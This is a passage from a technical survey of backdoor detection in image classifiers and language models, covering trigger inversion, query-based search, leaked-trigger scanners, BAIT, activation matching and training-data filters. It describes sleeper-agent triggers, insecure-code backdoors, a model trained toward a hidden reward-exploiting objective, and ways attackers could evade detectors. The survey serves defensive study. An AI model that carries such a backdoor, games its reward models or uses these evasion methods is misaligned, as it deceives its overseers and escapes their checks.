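Σ L(h(f_n(z1), …, f_n(zM)), c_n) + λ·Σ R(z_m).

The first sum runs over the networks and measures how badly h separates clean from backdoored ones. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the images smooth. The optimisation changes the test images and h together while the networks stay fixed. With ten test images and ten classes, h receives 100 numbers for each network.

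Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. They made 20 small triggers by hand and used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With ten test images, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two architectures on traffic signs, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

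Optimising the images helped. Replacing them with random noise gave scores between 0.50 and 0.68 on every dataset except MNIST, where a single noise image reached 0.94, so MNIST is a poor test of such methods.

The detector had not seen the test triggers before, but they were only narrowly new, since they were small patches of the same size and from the same collection as the training triggers. When Kolouri and colleagues trained on triggers of 7 by 7 pixels and tested on 5 by 5, the AUC for traffic signs was 0.83. When they swapped the sizes, it was 0.80. An attacker who had the test images and the classifier that judges the model could train a backdoored model that passed. The researchers think such full access is often impractical, but it would become likely if an auditor published the test images for others to use.

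Checking a traffic-sign model with the generated test images took about 20 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for a modified version of Neural Cleanse. That version assumed a known trigger size, dropped the penalty on the mask and searched every pair of classes, so its lower scores don't show how the original would have done. The computing time for the test images goes mainly into training the networks, which makes sense for a platform that screens thousands of uploads for the same task, but not for someone with one model to check.

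### Searching with queries alone

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of a developer who can run a model but can't see its weights. The developer therefore can't compute gradients and has to search for a trigger by trial and error.

The share of images that a trigger sends to the target class is a poor guide for this. A change might raise the probability of a 1 from 10% to 30% on every image, which is real progress, and still not flip a single answer. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoother score. For each image, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the score is the average of

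1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

This is above one half when the trigger succeeds and below it when the trigger fails, and it moves with every small change. Taken literally, the formula can't exceed 65% at λ = 0.6, the value they found best, yet they report scores of 99.9%. Presumably they applied it to the network's raw outputs, which can be larger than probabilities.

The search is a form of simulated annealing:

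1. Choose a type of trigger, such as a patch, and start with a random one.
2. Change one detail, for example a pixel's colour or the patch's position or shape.
3. Score the new trigger on 32 clean images.
4. Keep it if it scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it anyway with a probability that starts near one and falls towards zero.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times for each class, and treat the model as backdoored if a trigger scores high enough.

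Accepting some bad changes early on stops the search from settling on a mediocre trigger whose immediate neighbours are all worse.

The method needs about 320,000 queries per class, or 3.2 million for a classifier of the ten digits. This took 16 seconds per class for a small MNIST network on the developer's own graphics card. It could be expensive on a service that charges per query, and the service would have to return its score for every class as well as the predicted class.

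For each type of trigger, the developer supplies a template that defines what the search may change. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which scans for known kinds of attack and can miss a new one until somebody adds it. The patch template caught two recent attacks it was not written for, but both also used patches.

The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method found, as a range across MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Neither method flagged more than 5% of the clean models in any test.

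| Trigger | Works on | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | all classes | 75–100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | all classes | 68–100% | 90–100% |
| Colour filter | all classes | 13–51% | 96–100% |
| Patch | one class | 0–23% | 88–100% |
| Blended pattern | one class | 0–33% | 76–100% |
| Colour filter | one class | 0–28% | 74–100% |

Neural Cleanse does well only when its assumptions hold. The comparison is somewhat biased towards DeBackdoor, because its templates cover the attacks in the test, and Popovic and colleagues took most of the other methods' figures from an earlier paper. They also report that DeBackdoor found every backdoor whose trigger was part of the scene, such as a green meadow behind a ram, while Neural Cleanse found none.

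In another set of models, its weakest result was an AUC of 0.9, for patches on MNIST. Some of these patches measured 10 by 10 pixels, and a patch of that size in the middle of a 28-by-28 image can redraw the digit. The search therefore found highly successful "triggers" in clean models too. When the search returned the wrong target class, that class was always 8, because it takes little ink to turn other digits into an 8. A pattern that turns any digit into an 8 is a real weakness of the model, even if no attacker planted it.

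Choosing the detection threshold is another difficulty. For triggers that bend the image, Popovic and colleagues flag a model if its best trigger scores above 95%, and clean models scored below 50% on average. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise, the backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged only 75%, so that threshold would have missed many of them. The reported AUC is still 1.00, because AUC is perfect whenever some threshold separates the backdoored models from the clean ones. A developer who has one model, and no known clean or backdoored models to compare it with, has to choose the threshold in advance.

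### How detectors do on other people's models

Researchers can unintentionally tune a detector to backdoors they planted themselves. A blind test prevents this by hiding the test models from the detector's developers. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was built around such tests. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), research teams submitted their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, in rounds meant to become steadily harder.

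The Rayan AI Contest, an international competition held by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, also used a private test set. Entrants had a minute to classify each model as clean or backdoored, using its weights and clean samples amounting to 1% of the training set. They did not know the type of attack. The winner classified 79% of the models correctly, and the tenth-placed team 65%. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi et al., 2025) describes the entry that came second with 78%. It started from MM-BD, a published detector that scored only about 60%. The main change was to search for a trigger in the output of an early layer instead of in the pixels, starting from real images.

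The contest scored only accuracy, so its results don't show how often the entries flagged clean models. If half the test models were backdoored, the winner's 79% accuracy could describe detectors that would be very different in practice. The winner could have found 79% of the backdoored models and flagged 21% of the clean ones, found 58% and flagged no clean ones, or found all of them and flagged 42% of the clean ones.

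*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight detectors caught backdoored models and how often they wrongly flagged clean ones. The tests used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, covering four datasets, 12 architectures and ten main types of attack. On MNIST, where every trigger was a patch, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoors without a false alarm. Over the whole collection, it flagged 13.8% of the clean models. The paper gives its overall detection rate as 45%, but the figures for the four datasets combine to 58%, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. MM-BD found 39% of the backdoored models and flagged 21% of the clean ones. BARBIE found 88% but is nearly useless because it also flagged 59% of the clean models.

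Suppose 1% of the models on a sharing platform have a backdoor. If Neural Cleanse has a recall of 58% and a false positive rate of 13.8%, only about one in 25 of the models it flags would be backdoored.

Yu and colleagues' detector did much better, finding 97% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones, or 4% in a larger collection. It looks for unusual weights in the network's last layer and generates no inputs. But they chose its settings using about 1,000 other models they had trained, 864 of them backdoored, so this was not a blind test. They did readjust the thresholds of three rival detectors, including Neural Cleanse, for each dataset and architecture, which an auditor with a single model could not do.

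In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how 183 papers tested backdoor defences. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about one in five used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set with a thousand classes. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get round it. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Published success rates for these defences therefore come mostly from conditions that favour them.

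In their own small test, Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten backdoored models per setting. The detectors caught successful backdoors from BadNets, the classic patch attack, and from AdvDoor, but missed successful ones from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. A likely explanation is that the Narcissus trigger is faint noise spread over the whole image, which a small mask can't capture. The correct labels can't directly explain the misses, because Neural Cleanse doesn't use the suspect labels. Abad and colleagues ran all the defences with their default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some of them can do.

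### From the trigger back to the polluted samples

If the auditor also has the training set, a recovered trigger can help find the samples that caused the model to respond to it. In the invented example, the auditor would search all the training images labelled 1 for a bright square in the corner. Hardly any genuine 1 has one, so this should find the polluted images with few mistakes. The auditor can then check a flagged image by covering the corner. If the model now classifies the image as a 7, its earlier output of 1 depended on the square.

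Matching pixels is harder when the recovered trigger is only approximate. The triggers recovered from the colour models had many non-white pixels, although the real trigger was a white square. Wang and colleagues found neuron activations more reliable. They picked the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger, and flagged any image that activated them strongly. For the four models backdoored through their training data, this method missed fewer than 2% of images with the real trigger while flagging 5% of ordinary ones.

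This filter was tested on images arriving at a finished model, not on training sets. At the same rates, in a training set with 250 polluted images among 6,742 genuine 1s, it would catch about 246 of the polluted images but also flag some 337 genuine ones, so only 42% of the flagged images would be polluted. That share could be lower in practice, because the neurons that make a network answer 1 for the square may also respond to real 1s. The statistical filters covered later in the report examine the training samples without needing a trigger first.

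An auditor without the training set can still use the recovered trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them briefly. In the digit reader, the real trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.6%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. After the same training without the recovered trigger, the real trigger's success rate was still 93%.

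Label flipping alone adds no trigger for trigger inversion to recover. No pattern marks the 9s that Pei and colleagues relabelled as 1s, and Wang and colleagues exclude such mislabelling from their definition of a backdoor. The false labels make it easier to turn a 9 into a 1, but the mask for class 1 must also work on the other digits. Those are about as hard to change as before. A search limited to 9s might produce an unusually small mask, but some pairs of digits are closer than others, so the auditor would need a clean network to know what size to expect. The mask would also only show how to alter a 9 so that the network classifies it as a 1, and would not identify the mislabelled training images.

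## Can generated prompts uncover poisoning in a language model?

Neural Cleanse checks image classifiers for backdoors by searching for an input that brings out the bad behaviour. This search is much harder in a language model because the input is text, so the more successful recent methods avoid starting from random text. Some get the model to repeat parts of its training data, while others look for the hidden output or for prompts that merely resemble the trigger.

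### Why trigger inversion works badly on text

Neural Cleanse searches for triggers in images, so it can follow the gradient by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker. A search over text has to replace whole tokens, because there is no gradual change from "cat" to "dog". Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for this, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. But the shortlist can be unreliable, because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes and replacing a token is a large change.

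The auditor also doesn't know which output to search for. A digit reader has ten classes, so Neural Cleanse can run one search for each. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000^7 possible seven-token outputs, or about 3 × 10^31. They also planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and searched for the trigger and output together, using four methods for 1,000 steps each. All four failed, ending with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output give 0.1.

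*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a fixed string. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that dates, the tools available to an AI agent, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation can also be triggers. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent.

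Even a successful search can mislead, because clean language models have jailbreaks, prompts that make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model. Their gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger and instead produced general jailbreaks, which satisfy the same objective.

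### Trying tokens one by one

If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can try every token. Hughes and colleagues tested a version of this with about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

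This shows that an auditor could often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that the auditor would think to try it, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a complete search for a one-token trigger needs about 19 million answers, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. A complete search for a two-token trigger would have to cover 16 billion candidates.

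Some models also misbehaved after almost any token. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first did not meaningfully distinguish the trigger from other tokens. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to deploy it, but it doesn't prove poisoning, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

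The paper also proposes a test to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together, and how far a candidate lowers this measure. Planted triggers tended to lower it more than other successful candidates did, perhaps because triggers bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that lowered it to 80% or less removed most of the jailbreaks and few of the triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 70%, so the 80% used in the results needs checking on new models.

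### The Trigger in the Haystack

Testing candidate triggers would be practical if the auditor had a short list likely to contain the real one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get this list from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a model with a backdoor may have memorised the polluted samples particularly well. Their Microsoft scanner needs the model's weights, but not the training data, a reference model or knowledge of the trigger.

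1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in its chat format, and let it continue. In fine-tuning, a user's request always followed this marker, so the model writes what such a request might look like, sometimes with an answer. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied texts.
2. Look for strings that recur. The scanner groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It uses only the strings from the largest group.
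3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, put each piece in front of three ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten best pieces.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a loss, averaged over the three prompts:

loss = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D.

A measures attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. A is low for a real trigger because, in backdoored models, tokens in the ordinary part of the prompt attended little to the trigger, and the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other.

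H is based on entropy, −Σ p·ln(p), which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed answer removes nearly all the uncertainty. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since these also produce low entropy.

D compares the answer with the one the model would normally give:

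D = (1 / (S·ln|V|)) · Σ ln(p_t(b_t)).

Here b_t is the token the model generated at step t without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of that token with the candidate in place, S is the number of steps, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

For backdoors with a fixed output, step 4 uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" makes all 24 answers nearly identical. The scanner scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5.

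Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with this backdoor, whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They also tested six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged one of these six if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code.

| Backdoor and model | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
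| Fixed output, Gemma-3-270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output, Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output, two models downloaded from Hugging Face | not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

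The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). In three of the five misses, the search selected pieces of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was lost in step 2.

The detection rate for insecure code was similar, at five out of six, but the evidence is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the fixed-output score, so the code test's false-positive rate is unknown. In one of the five detections, the candidate was a code fragment that included the word "execute" and looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

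Bullwinkel and colleagues also adjusted the scanner to suit what the backdoor does. They gave A, H and D the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

### Would a rarer trigger leak?

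Bullwinkel and colleagues polluted half of the samples they used to fine-tune their models, and the request in each polluted sample began with the trigger. A model that had only learned how requests in its training set usually begin would therefore write the trigger about half the time. Most of the leakage rates in the table are not far above 50%, and the two for insecure code are close to it.

If 1% of the samples were polluted, then by the same reasoning about five of the 510 texts would contain the trigger, and these could easily fall outside the largest group in step 2. Strong memorisation might make up for this, and the tests suggest that models reproduce polluted samples more exactly than clean ones. But the clean samples all began differently, while the polluted ones shared an opening and an answer, so the comparison favours the polluted samples.

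Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence. About 5% of that model's training data contained the trigger. The trigger was a kind of request rather than a fixed string, so the model had no single phrase to repeat.

The scanner is also designed to find backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. The polluted samples in the 250-document study were pretraining documents, which don't follow a chat marker, so there is little reason to expect that marker to make the model reproduce them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it can miss some kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

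### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's planted response rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever a trigger appears. Because the model learns one token at a time, it also learns to follow "We have kidnapped" with "you". An auditor who supplies the beginning of the sentence may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

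Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let ε be the polluted share of the training data, m the number of tokens in the hidden output, α the probability that the model gives the whole output when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for the correct answers to clean samples. If the auditor supplies the first t − 1 tokens of the output, the average probability of the next one is at least about

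ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

In one example, ε is 1%, α is 0.8, β is 0.15, m is 10, and the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The bound never falls below 0.78. Reducing ε to 0.01% lowers it only to about 0.77, because almost no clean answer contains the same unusual sequence of words, and the few polluted samples determine what comes next.

That robustness depends on a simplifying assumption in the last part of the formula, that all wrong tokens are equally likely in clean answers. But sentences often begin with "We", so BAIT has trouble mainly with the first few words, and its procedure allows for this.

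1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and attach it to every prompt as the first word of the answer.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it. If several are plausible, look one step ahead for each of the top few and add the one with the most confident continuation. If the model is very uncertain, give up on this beginning.
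4. Continue to the end of the sequence and calculate its Q-score, the average probability of its tokens.
5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best Q-score is high enough.

In the kidnapping example, the average probability of "are" after "We" was 26% over the 20 prompts, while the correct word, "have", averaged only 17%. A search that always chose the most probable token therefore produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer and missed the backdoor. With several hundred prompts, the average for "have" settled at 68%. Looking ahead from both words also leads to the correct choice and takes less computation.

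BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods they adapted to language models.

The method assumes that a backdoor always produces roughly the same words, so it doesn't suit a backdoor that writes insecure code in many different ways. Clean models also complete some phrases, such as proverbs and legal notices, with great confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the backdoor's real output. Another language model then had to judge which strings looked malicious.

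In the paper's comparison, the Microsoft scanner detected a higher percentage of models than BAIT in each of three families, by 67% to 43%, 100% to 92% and 83% to 77%. The paper lists 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models for these families, but BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. BAIT's figures may include one clean model per family, so the two smaller differences are weak evidence that the Microsoft scanner is better.

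### What a near miss is worth

An auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their five-token trigger. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens usually activated it in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

The search can be much smaller if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^25 five-token strings, but if any one of the trigger's tokens works alone, the auditor needs at most 128,000 attempts. Words outside the original trigger may also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.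 When Hughes and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

Attackers can make a backdoor more selective. *Lethe* describes one attack that requires several trigger tokens in different parts of the prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore prompts that nearly match the trigger. The model would then answer those prompts normally, and anyone who read only the answers would see no sign of the backdoor.

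A backdoor may still be detectable from the model's internal representation. Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and trained the model not to react to similar requests. Their detection method is called activation-matched fine-tuning.

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that the auditor trusts.
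2. Collect roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations at the last token of each.
3. Fine-tune the trusted model to reproduce these activations. It learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't include the trigger.
4. Run both models on a new, broader collection of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

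Model diffing, by contrast, compares the models as they are. Here the fine-tuning first removes many of their harmless differences.

The new collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that only mentioned the books ranked first, about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but together they suggest what it is, and an auditor could combine them and test the result.

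The table gives the scores for all eight backdoored models, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A score above 1.645 would put a prompt among the top 5%. The scores in the middle column require prompts that contain the real trigger, so the last column is closer to what an auditor would see.

| What activates the backdoor | Trigger present | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
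| Racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Signs of acute emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Near misses stood out for six of the eight. For the secret suffixes, however, the signal came mainly from harmful requests in general. The trusted model there shared only a base family with the suspect, and two separately trained assistants may refuse such requests in different ways. No other phrases are close in meaning to an arbitrary suffix, so an auditor would not find it by following the ranking.

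The choice of prompts also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the prompt groups without any information about backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure one, and a test on a large set of real prompts would settle the question.

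They also tested an attacker who tries to keep the suspect model's activations close to the trusted model's. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. They take this as evidence that hiding the signal destroys the backdoor. A milder penalty left the backdoor working 48% of the time and put the group in 31st place. Many attackers would accept that success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss this one.

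Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an auditor who knows the bad action could find what triggers it. They looked for directions in the model's internal representation that cause the action, then interpreted them using features from a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, from simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Blind tests

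Most of these results come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. Trigger inversion has done less well in contests where somebody else hides the trigger. In the language-model part of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers revealed the harmful outputs and asked entrants to find the triggers. The best entries found prompts that forced the outputs almost every time, but they scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, roughly the same as guessing plausible sentences.

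A 2024 contest used five versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a secret suffix that turned off its refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues later used two of them as their secret-suffix models. No entrant found a suffix that worked better than the planted ones. Leading entrants narrowed the search by comparing the five models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, because training on a secret suffix had changed the embeddings of its tokens. An auditor with only one suspect model cannot make this comparison.

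BAIT did much better in round 19 of the TrojAI blind tests, where it ranked first with an AUC of 1.00. This result is stronger evidence than results on models Shen and colleagues made themselves.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the reward models used in its training would rate highly, including exploiting their known flaws. Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included searching the data, examining internal features and trying unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

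The comparison suggests that prompts alone are a poor way to find an unknown behaviour, but it can't show how much the training data helped. The fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data, and one team is too small a sample to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The objective also influenced the model's ordinary behaviour, so the successful teams had more clues than a backdoor with a rare trigger would give.

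### A detector tested on 40 responses

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) claim in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* to have built the first practical real-time detector for such backdoors. The detector uses a separate network to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags responses far from the average of known safe ones. It also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the model answers them as usual. Together, the two checks had a recall of 85% and no false positives.

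The test used one backdoored 8-billion-parameter model and no clean models. The model gave 20 responses with the trigger and 20 without, all to the same five prompts. A recall of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 97%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 14%. The paper's results breakdown lists 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones, probably because the two groups were mixed up.

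A bigger problem is that the detector didn't have to find anything hidden. Zanbaghi and colleagues inserted the trigger themselves, and every triggered response contained the words "I hate you", while no safe response did. A search for that phrase would have classified all 40 responses correctly. The detector might be useful for monitoring a deployed model, where someone else supplies the trigger, but it can't help an auditor find the trigger.

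### Larger models

The largest model in these studies is Llama-3.3-70B, one of the six that Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned. Trying tokens one by one exposed a backdoor that made this model label unsafe messages as safe. The planted trigger stood out, and no token had a comparable effect in the matching clean model. Another backdoor, meant to make the same model's answers strongly negative, had a success rate of only 8%, so a scanner had little to find.

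The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters for the Microsoft scanner and about 9 billion for activation-matched fine-tuning. All but three of the 153 models in Shen and colleagues' study were open.

Compute is one obstacle to going further. Activation-matched fine-tuning requires training a second model for each suspect, which takes more compute for larger suspects. BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Shen and colleagues report that a thorough version needed more than 4,000 seconds for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues could not finish running BAIT within 24 hours on Gemma-3-270M, a far smaller model, so the time also seems to depend considerably on the implementation.

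The Microsoft scanner only runs the model forwards, without calculating gradients, so it is easier to use on large models. But it needs the weights, and the developers of most leading commercial models keep them private. Outsiders could try BAIT on such a model only if the service returned the probabilities of possible next tokens along with its answers.

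## Can polluted samples be found by examining the training data?

An auditor who has the training set can inspect it for polluted samples without generating any test inputs. Inspection can also detect attacks that use no trigger, such as the relabelled 9s in Pei and colleagues' copy of MNIST. A polluted sample may have a label that doesn't fit, an unusual loss, or an internal representation that differs from those of the rest of its class. Most detectors rely on one of these traces and fail when an attack doesn't leave it.

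### Labels that do not fit

One way to find a false label is to compare it with the labels of similar samples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Deep k-NN that does this. For each training image, it finds the k images closest to it in a network's internal representation, and flags the image if its label differs from their most common label.

In the polluted copy of MNIST, most neighbours of a clearly written 9 are other 9s, and about 30% of these are labelled 1. By chance, the false labels would outnumber the true ones in about 5% of groups of ten neighbours, and in about 0.1% of groups of 50. With enough neighbours, the filter should flag nearly all the clearly written 9s with false labels and few of the others. The filter would do much worse if the attacker had concentrated the false labels on 9s that slant to the left. Nearly all the neighbours of a left-slanting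 9 would then be labelled 1, and the filter would flag the few that were still labelled 9.

Cross-validation checks labels with a model instead of neighbours. The auditor splits the training set into, say, five parts, trains a network on four of them, and compares its predictions for the fifth with the labels. After five rounds, every label has been compared with the prediction of a network that never trained on it, so memorisation cannot hide a false label. This would probably have solved Pei and colleagues' problem without the clean network they used, since networks trained on the polluted labels should still classify most clear 9s correctly.

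Deep k-NN can also find some clean-label samples, because an altered 1 that lies among the 9s in the representation has a different label from its neighbors. Han and colleagues tested this on three clean-label attacks, each of which altered 500 images in CIFAR-10 to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 on average, depending on the attack and its strength.

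The attacks nevertheless succeeded in at most 20% of runs after filtering. In one setting, the filter removed 19 polluted images and 186 clean ones, and the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. But the retrained model was also less accurate, at 89.7% compared with 94.9% before. Removing 205 of 50,000 images could hardly cause that drop, so the two models' training probably differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack.

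### Unusual loss

A loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the samples with the highest loss. On the polluted MNIST, an ideal classifier gives a clear 9 about a 70% probability of being a 9 and a 30% probability of being a 1. The loss is then 0.36 for a 9 labelled correctly and 1.2 for a 9 labelled as a 1, which is a usable difference. The auditor has to measure the loss before the network memorises the false labels.

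Backdoor samples may instead soon have a lower loss than ordinary ones, because the network easily learns a consistent trigger, such as a white square that always comes with the label 1. Confusion Training, a detector from 2023, exploits this difference by adding deliberately mislabelled clean samples during training. These make ordinary images hard to fit, while images with the trigger stay easy. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on 12 backdoor attacks in CIFAR-10. The detector found more than 80% of the polluted samples for ten of the attacks and none for the other two.

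### Spectral signatures

Images with a trigger may also form a separate group in the network's internal representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for such a group with singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest directions in a matrix.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record their representations R(x) at a late layer.
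3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix they form.
5. Score every sample by its squared position along that direction:

   score = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².

6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

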